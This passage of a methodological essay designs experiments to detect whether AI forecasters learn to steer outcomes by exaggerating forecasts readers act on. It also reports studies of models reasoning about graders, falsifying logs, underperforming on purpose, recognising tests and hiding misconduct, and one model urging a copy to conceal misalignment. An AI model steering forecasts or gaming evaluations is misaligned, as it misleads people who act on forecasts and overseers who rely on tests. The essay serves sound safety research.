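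Further tests can change the subject from films to bank runs, or the readers from private backers to a government agency. The election in which confident forecasts keep supporters at home is a harder test, because the best-scoring forecast there is closer to even odds than the honest one. If a model steers on new films but not in the election, it may have learned a rule about films, or it may have failed to work out the less familiar way that voters respond to forecasts. Giving it the influence function would help to tell these explanations apart.

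### What to tell the model

Experimenters should vary both what they tell the model about its influence and what they ask it for. They can leave influence unmentioned, tell the model that readers will see the forecast and may act on it, or give it the exact function. They can ask for an accurate forecast or for the best possible score. When they ask for an accurate forecast, they should define it in the prompt as one that matches the film's chance after publication.

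| What the prompt says about influence | Steering when asked for accuracy | Steering when asked for the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The model is disposed to steer without any prompting | It inferred its influence and used it to follow the instruction |
| Readers may act on the forecast | A reminder was enough to set off steering | It worked out the size of the effect, or guessed its direction |
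| The exact function | It steered against the instruction, with full knowledge | It obeyed, and could find the best report |

The bottom-right cell tests ability. A model that announces 60% there may be unable to find the best report, or may refuse to exaggerate even when asked. Steering in the bottom-left cell is the most worrying result in the table, because neither ignorance nor obedience explains it. The model could still have misunderstood the instruction, so the experimenter should also ask it to restate the instruction in the quiz described earlier.

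Model size can have different effects under the two prompts. Suppose that as models get larger, the share of influence gain rises from 10% to 80% when the prompt asks for the best score, but stays near zero when it asks for accuracy. Larger models would then be better at doing what the prompt asked, but would show no greater tendency to steer outcomes unasked.

Prompt wording can also change forecasts even when the forecasts don't influence the outcome. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave models the same news articles and asked for either a direct forecast or a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. With the script, the Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and Qwen3-235B's improved slightly, from 0.192 to 0.187. The change of 0.064 for o3 is larger than the entire influence gain of 0.04 at a slope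 of 0.5.

Adding one sentence to a prompt can reverse a trend across models. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of Covid-19 series, the correlation between capability and accuracy went from −0.49 to +0.39. So the experimenter should write several versions of each prompt and use the same versions in the control, changing only the statement about readers so that it is true in each condition. The effect of mentioning influence is the change it causes in the influential condition minus the change the matching statement causes in the control.

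### What written reasoning can show

A model might write that announcing 100% would bring in every reader, recalculate the film's chance, and then announce 100%. If it also forecast honestly in the control, this would be good evidence that it accounted for its influence and searched for a better score. The written reasoning would also help distinguish steering from slow drift, which needs no such calculation.

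The absence of such a passage proves much less, because a model trained on scores may have learned that high forecasts score better without ever stating why. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can produce reasoning that rationalises the outcome. So a steering model might forecast 100% and give the director's popularity as the reason. The experimenter can test that explanation by rewriting the page so that the director's last three films failed. If the forecast stays at 100%, the director's popularity wasn't the reason.

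A model can mention its forecast's influence in its reasoning without taking that influence into account. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a currency reform in its hyperinflation forecast but still followed the trend. To see whether the reasoning matters, the experimenter can delete the passage about readers, let the model continue from the edited text, and compare the new forecast with the old one. Raters should judge the reasoning without knowing which version of the world it came from. Training should neither reward nor punish reasoning about readers, because the model could learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing its forecasts.

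### Leakage and other faults in forecasting tests

In the simulated world, the computer draws the outcome after the forecast, so the model can't have read the answer. A model may have read the answers to past questions, though, and these questions are used both to train one group of models and, usually, to measure forecasting skill. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways in which answers leak.

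Sometimes the choice of question reveals the answer. If someone in 2025 grades a forecast of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes would not have been possible until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one benchmark were trivial for this kind of reason. Search results can also reflect later events, even when they are restricted by date. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with Covid-19. Developers' stated cut-off dates for a model's knowledge aren't reliable. Training on one question can also give away the answer to another, for example if a model learns who won an election before it forecasts the primaries.

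Leakage matters here because it rewards certainty. A model that can often deduce the answer learns to forecast 0% or 100%, and may do the same in the film world. If larger models are better at finding the clues, their overconfidence would grow with size. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, reduced leakage with date limits on searches and data, a language model that removed suspicious results, and a block on pages that reveal outcomes. An audit found that 1.5% still got through. It would be safer to train on events that happened after the model's release, or to wait for the outcomes, as Han and colleagues did.

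Models can also copy human forecasts. Prediction markets publish their odds, and Han and colleagues didn't block their models from reading them. A copied forecast is weak evidence of a model's skill, so the experimenter should either hide the odds or show them to every model.

When developers select the best-scoring forecaster, as the outer loop does, correlated questions can favor lucky guesses over honest forecasts. Suppose 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster announces 50% on each and has a loss of 0.25. A forecaster that guesses the winner and answers every question with 0% or 100% accordingly has a loss of 0 or 1, with equal chances. If 20 such forecasters guess at random, at least one will almost certainly have a perfect score, and the outer loop will copy it. Its extreme forecasts would look like steering even though it influenced nothing. Drawing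 each film's outcome independently removes this problem, and anything that remains would show up in the control.

The software around a model can hide steering. Murphy's system averages five attempts, adjusts the result for calibration, and limits each submitted forecast to between 5% and 95%. These steps are sensible for ordinary forecasting, but at a slope of 0.5 the limit alone would stop any forecaster from capturing more than about 88% of the influence gain, and the calibration step could pull an exaggerated forecast back toward the truth. The experimenter should therefore publish and score the model's unadjusted forecast. Murphy also found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in performance, so every model should answer the same questions and be compared question by question.

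## What the results can say about frontier systems

The largest forecaster in the 720-run experiment would have about a billion parameters, and it would have trained only on films whose backers always see its forecast. A frontier forecaster is much larger and has been trained in many other ways. People may read its forecasts, ignore them or weigh them against others. Some of these differences would make the experiment exaggerate the risk of steering, and others would hide it.

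### How much influence real forecasts have

The 720 runs use slopes of 0.5 and 0.8. Nobody knows the typical slope for real forecasts, but it may well be small. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how decisions would change the outcome.

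As a forecaster's influence falls, the reward for steering falls faster. For a film with an honest forecast of 60%, the influence gain is 0.01s²/(1 − 2s), where s is the slope, for slopes up to about 0.44. At a slope of 0.05, the gain is about 0.00003, less than 1/1,400 of the gain at 0.5. The best-scoring report at that slope is 60.6%. Strong steering in the experiment would therefore be weak evidence about a forecaster with so little influence.

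On the other hand, the average slope can be low even when a few forecasts are very influential. Suppose 1% of a service's forecasts have a slope of 0.8 and the rest have no effect. The average slope is 0.008, but the average gain is 0.0016, the same as if every question had a slope of 0.27. A more capable model might also be better at recognising the influential 1%. The experimenter can partly address this by adding slopes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 to the sweep, and by training on mixtures in which only a few films respond to forecasts.

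The film forecaster gets its score at once, but a real forecaster of loan defaults may wait a year. Long delays leave fewer scored forecasts to learn from, so an experiment with instant outcomes would overstate how quickly steering develops. Long delays also give people more time to react to a forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* describes Covid-19 forecasters who chose short horizons because new public-health measures would have little time to change the numbers. The most influential forecasts may therefore supply the least training data. A simulation could reproduce this by giving some films a steeper slope but fewer scored outcomes.

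### Whether people respond to forecasts

*Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes* (Gorny, Groos and Strobel, 2024) tested whether AI predictions change the behaviour they describe. In the experiment, 754 people recruited online played the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. A model trained on about 15,700 earlier decisions used each player's age, income and other details to predict whether they would give at most a quarter, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. Players who saw their prediction gave 31.46% on average, while those who saw none gave 35.83%.

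Seeing the predictions changed how much people gave, but had no significant effect on how far their gifts fell outside the predicted range. A forecaster scored on the exact amount might therefore have had some influence to exploit, but one scored on the range would have had no detectable influence. Each player saw either the model's own prediction for them or nothing, so we can't estimate the slope, or even say whether a higher prediction would have led to a larger or smaller gift.

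In a third group, a human reviewer decided whether players would see the prediction. Players who learned that the reviewer had found the tool unhelpful and withheld its prediction gave only about 29%. Telling people that a forecast is missing can apparently affect them as much as showing it. Researchers who compare published with withheld forecasts should therefore leave the space blank instead of announcing that something is missing.

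Prediction markets publish probabilities to much larger audiences, but the evidence that they change events is weaker. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) proposes that a price move affects behaviour when it lasts, many traders contribute to it and they trade mostly in one direction. On Polymarket, the price of a Trump victory rose by about 11 points after both the June 2024 presidential debate and the assassination attempt in July. Four hours later, only two points of the first rise remained, while the second had held in full. Nechepurenko expects the second rise to have had more effect on donors, officials and journalists, who pay more attention to such prices than voters do.

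This is a hypothesis about behaviour, because Nechepurenko didn't measure what any of these people did. Parts of the calculation also rest on rough judgement, and one-sided trading raises the predicted effect even though it can be a sign of manipulation. Nechepurenko says the size of any effect is still unknown, and that measuring it requires price changes that weren't caused by anything that could also have affected the event.

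Researchers might be able to create such changes. According to *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026), deliberate experimental trades can cause price changes that don't quickly reverse. If researchers chose the direction of each trade at random, they could check whether events later followed the prices. They should do this only on harmless questions, because trading this way on an election would manipulate a price that voters and donors might act on.

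### Rival forecasts

The film's backers see one forecast, but real audiences often see several. If backers average the forecasts of four websites and the other three announce the honest 60%, a slope of 0.8 for the average becomes 0.2 for each site. The influence gain falls by a factor of 240, from 0.16 to about 0.0007. An experiment with a single forecaster would greatly overstate the incentive in this case.

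But the rivals may not be independent. If all four sites publish the same model's number, that model's slope returns to 0.8. Forecasts from different models could also move together if those models had learned to steer in the same direction. The experimenter can test this by running films with four forecasters, first from separate training runs and then as copies of one model.

### What frontier training adds

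The film forecaster trains on one objective, while developers train frontier models to continue text, follow instructions, solve graded problems and refuse harmful requests. When a frontier model answers a user's question about the future, usually nobody scores the answer against the outcome. Any steering of the outcome would then have to come from habits the model learned in other training, so an experiment that rewards influence directly could overstate the risk. The experiment could also understate the risk if training for high scores on other tasks made a model look for ways to score well on forecasts.

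There is evidence that this kind of side effect happens. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied part of the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its answers would be graded and who might be checking them, including in tests unlike its training tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, which also appeared where the length stayed about the same.

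Later training reduced the model's misconduct in one test and increased it in another. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, misconduct fell from 95.2% of samples to 0.7% by the time of release. In a test that gave it a reason to answer questions badly on purpose, misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A forecaster's honesty partway through training is therefore weak evidence of how honest the finished model will be. An experimenter can mix film forecasts with instruction-following and graded problems, then measure steering after each stage of training.

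### Comparing models of different capability

Outsiders can't afford to train a frontier model at six sizes. They can test published model families, but the members often differ in training data and tuning as well as size. If the largest member had more honesty training, that training could hide an effect of size. If it had more training on graded problems, an increase in steering caused by that training might be mistaken for an effect of size. Giving the base models the same tuning before testing them removes some of these differences, but not those in the original training data.

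A developer could run a cleaner test with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints from early and late in one training run, so the network and its original data stayed the same. To test forecasting, a developer could give ten checkpoints the same films, with and without influence, and plot each one's share of influence gain against its forecasting skill in the control.

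If steering increases across those checkpoints, something in the training caused it, but the cause could be either greater ability or more practice at earning rewards. The developer could separate these by including checkpoints from before reinforcement learning, when the model was gaining knowledge but had not yet trained for high scores. If steering already increases across these earlier checkpoints, practice at earning rewards isn't necessary for the increase. If the increase starts only with reinforcement learning, size alone is a poor explanation. The earlier checkpoints may not follow instructions, so the prompt should include examples of the answer format.

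### When a model recognises the test

A language model could classify a page about a fictional film and its 1,000 readers as a likely test. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported measurements of test awareness from o3's training run. The share of samples with a statement that o3 was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

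*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, 2025) describes evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Covert misconduct increased when researchers deleted a model's remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks.

Later figures don't form a simple trend. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports awareness of alignment tests in 14% of samples from GPT-5. The news site Forkast reports 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint but 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. These figures count only what the models wrote. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI cautions in its documentation that a lower rate isn't necessarily good news. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without writing it down.

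A model could plausibly recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models directly whether 746 transcripts came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model from each of three developers did better than its predecessors. Models may notice less when nobody asks them.

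If larger models recognise the test more often, this could hide a real effect of scale. Suppose every model would capture the whole influence gain unless it recognised the test, in which case it would forecast honestly. If recognition rose from 2% in the smallest model to 43% in the largest, the average share captured would fall from 98% to 57%, which would look like a decline in steering. Recognition can also bias the results in the opposite direction, because a model that identifies the film as fictional may exaggerate more.

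The experimenter can measure how well the model recognizes tests at each size by asking separate copies of it to tell film transcripts from real forecasting requests. The same model should have answered both sets, because Li and colleagues found that the source of the real transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the transcripts' scores. Making tests more realistic can also make them harder to recognize. In some coding tasks built to resemble ordinary use, frontier models did little better than chance at identifying which sessions were tests. Recognition isn't a problem for the small networks in the 720 runs, because they have learned nothing about tests or the people who run them.

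### What a null result leaves open

If none of the stop-gradient forecasters steers at any of the six sizes, even on new films where their forecasts have influence, steering could still begin at a larger size. In Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment, cheating was much rarer at 1.5 billion parameters than at 7 billion.

But anyone can raise this objection to any null result, no matter how large the models are. It is stronger when someone can identify an ability that the tested models lacked, such as working out how backers would respond to an unfamiliar forecast. If language models of every size could calculate the best-scoring report when asked, and still announced the honest one, a missing ability would no longer be a good reason to expect a threshold. Larger models might still be more likely to act on that calculation, but that is a separate hypothesis and would need its own evidence.

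With frontier models, a null result may also reflect the choice of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates frontier models, says in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

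Without supporting evidence, METR's argument would make good behaviour as alarming as bad behaviour. METR gives specific evidence, including incidents in which a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal signs of misalignment. METR also says that checking for evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. Without such evidence, an honest forecast shouldn't count as a sign of concealed steering.

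### What a positive result leaves open

If larger policy-gradient forecasters capture more of the influence gain at a slope of 0.8, that would show that larger models learn to steer more readily when every film responds strongly to their forecasts and each forecast is scored immediately. Ordinary training might still not produce steering, because most developers train forecasters on questions that are already settled.

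A positive result would still be useful because it would show that developers should avoid publishing a model's forecasts and then training the model on their scores. Developers could do this for ordinary commercial reasons, without meaning to reward influence. The result would be more useful if the experimenter then weakened the incentive step by step, by lowering the slope, using fewer outcomes and including a larger proportion of films that nobody can influence. If steering disappeared below a slope of 0.2 and real forecasts had slopes near 0.05, the finding would apply to few real services. By the earlier sample-size formula, a forecaster that learned only by comparing scores would need about 200 million outcomes for each report to detect the gain at a slope of 0.05.

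Steering in the stop-gradient models would be harder to dismiss as a product of the reward, but it would support a claim about frontier systems only if it also appeared at realistic slopes.

### A randomised test with real forecasts

Real forecasts on unimportant questions would avoid several of these problems. For example, a model could forecast the chance that at least 40 people will attend each free evening talk at a group of public libraries. The libraries' website could show the forecast to visitors, and staff would count the audience.

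The first stage measures influence. The model forecasts every talk without knowing whether the site will publish its forecast, and a computer then picks a random half of the forecasts to publish. Suppose these are the results for talks with forecasts near 80% and near 30%.

| Forecast | Reached 40 people, forecast withheld | Reached 40 people, forecast published | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
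| 80% | 79% | 84% | +5 points |
| 30% | 31% | 26% | −5 points |

The effect of publishing rises by 10 points as the forecast rises by 50, which suggests a slope of 0.2. Publishing a forecast of 55% would have no effect. About 550 talks in each of the four groups, or 2,200 in total, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects.

This estimate of the slope assumes that audiences for popular and unpopular talks react the same way. To check this, the libraries could obtain forecasts from two equally accurate models and publish one at random. Any talk could then receive either forecast, and the libraries would never have to publish a made-up number. However, this test would need a large sample. If the two forecasts differed by 10 points, a slope of 0.2 would change attendance odds by only 2 points, and detecting that would take almost 20,000 talks.

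The second stage tests for steering. This time the computer decides whether visitors will see the forecast before the model makes one, and the prompt includes the actual decision. For a popular talk, the chance of reaching 40 people is 79% if the site withholds the forecast and 0.68 + 0.2p if it publishes a forecast of p. The honest forecast is therefore 79% when withheld and 85% when published, since publishing 85% makes the true chance 85%. A published forecast of about 97% gets the best expected score, but it raises the true chance to only 87%.

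An honest forecaster should therefore also change its forecast when it learns that people will see it, so the change alone is not evidence of steering. An error that appears only in published forecasts would be evidence. If the model's withheld forecasts are accurate but its published forecasts of 97% come true 87% of the time, it may be exaggerating where that improves its score. About 250 published and 250 withheld forecasts would be enough to detect an error of this size.

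Another possible explanation is that the model overestimates its influence. A model that estimated the slope at 0.42 would honestly arrive at 97%. A version of the quiz for the film forecasters, with questions about attendance, would help reveal this mistake.

To study capability, the libraries could randomly assign talks to models of different sizes from one family, with about 500 popular talks for each model. The readers and outcomes are real, so there is no fictional setting for the model to detect, although it might still infer that it is part of a study. Forecasts could also draw people from one talk to another on the same evening. Randomising whole weeks or libraries would limit this but require more talks.

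Comparing the forecasts a service has already published with those it kept private could be a misleading substitute for the experiment. The service may have tended to publish forecasts about well-known events, which differ from obscure ones in many other ways.

### Ethical limits

The libraries should get approval from an independent ethics board and tell visitors that some talks carry AI forecasts as part of a study. A general notice on the site would tell them without marking the talks whose forecasts are missing. The libraries should also set a stopping rule in advance, because a steering model could harm speakers. For example, if an unpopular talk has an honest published forecast of 25%, the best-scoring forecast is 17%, and publishing it would lower the chance of reaching 40 people to 23%.

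Nobody should train the model on the scores of its published forecasts during the study, since that could teach it to steer real people. The libraries can therefore test how existing models behave, but experiments on learning to steer should be run only in simulation.

Medical, credit and election forecasts are unsuitable for this design. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The forecast looks accurate, so a monitor that checked only accuracy would miss the harm. Withholding forecasts can also harm patients. Hospitals use readmission predictions to decide who gets follow-up care, so a patient whose forecast was withheld might lose that care.

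The library study's slope of 0.2 for evening talks is weak evidence of how lenders or doctors respond to a forecast, and researchers can't ethically randomise the questions where steering would do the most damage. For those questions, they could look for accidents that resemble an experiment, such as a technical fault that delays some of a service's forecasts.
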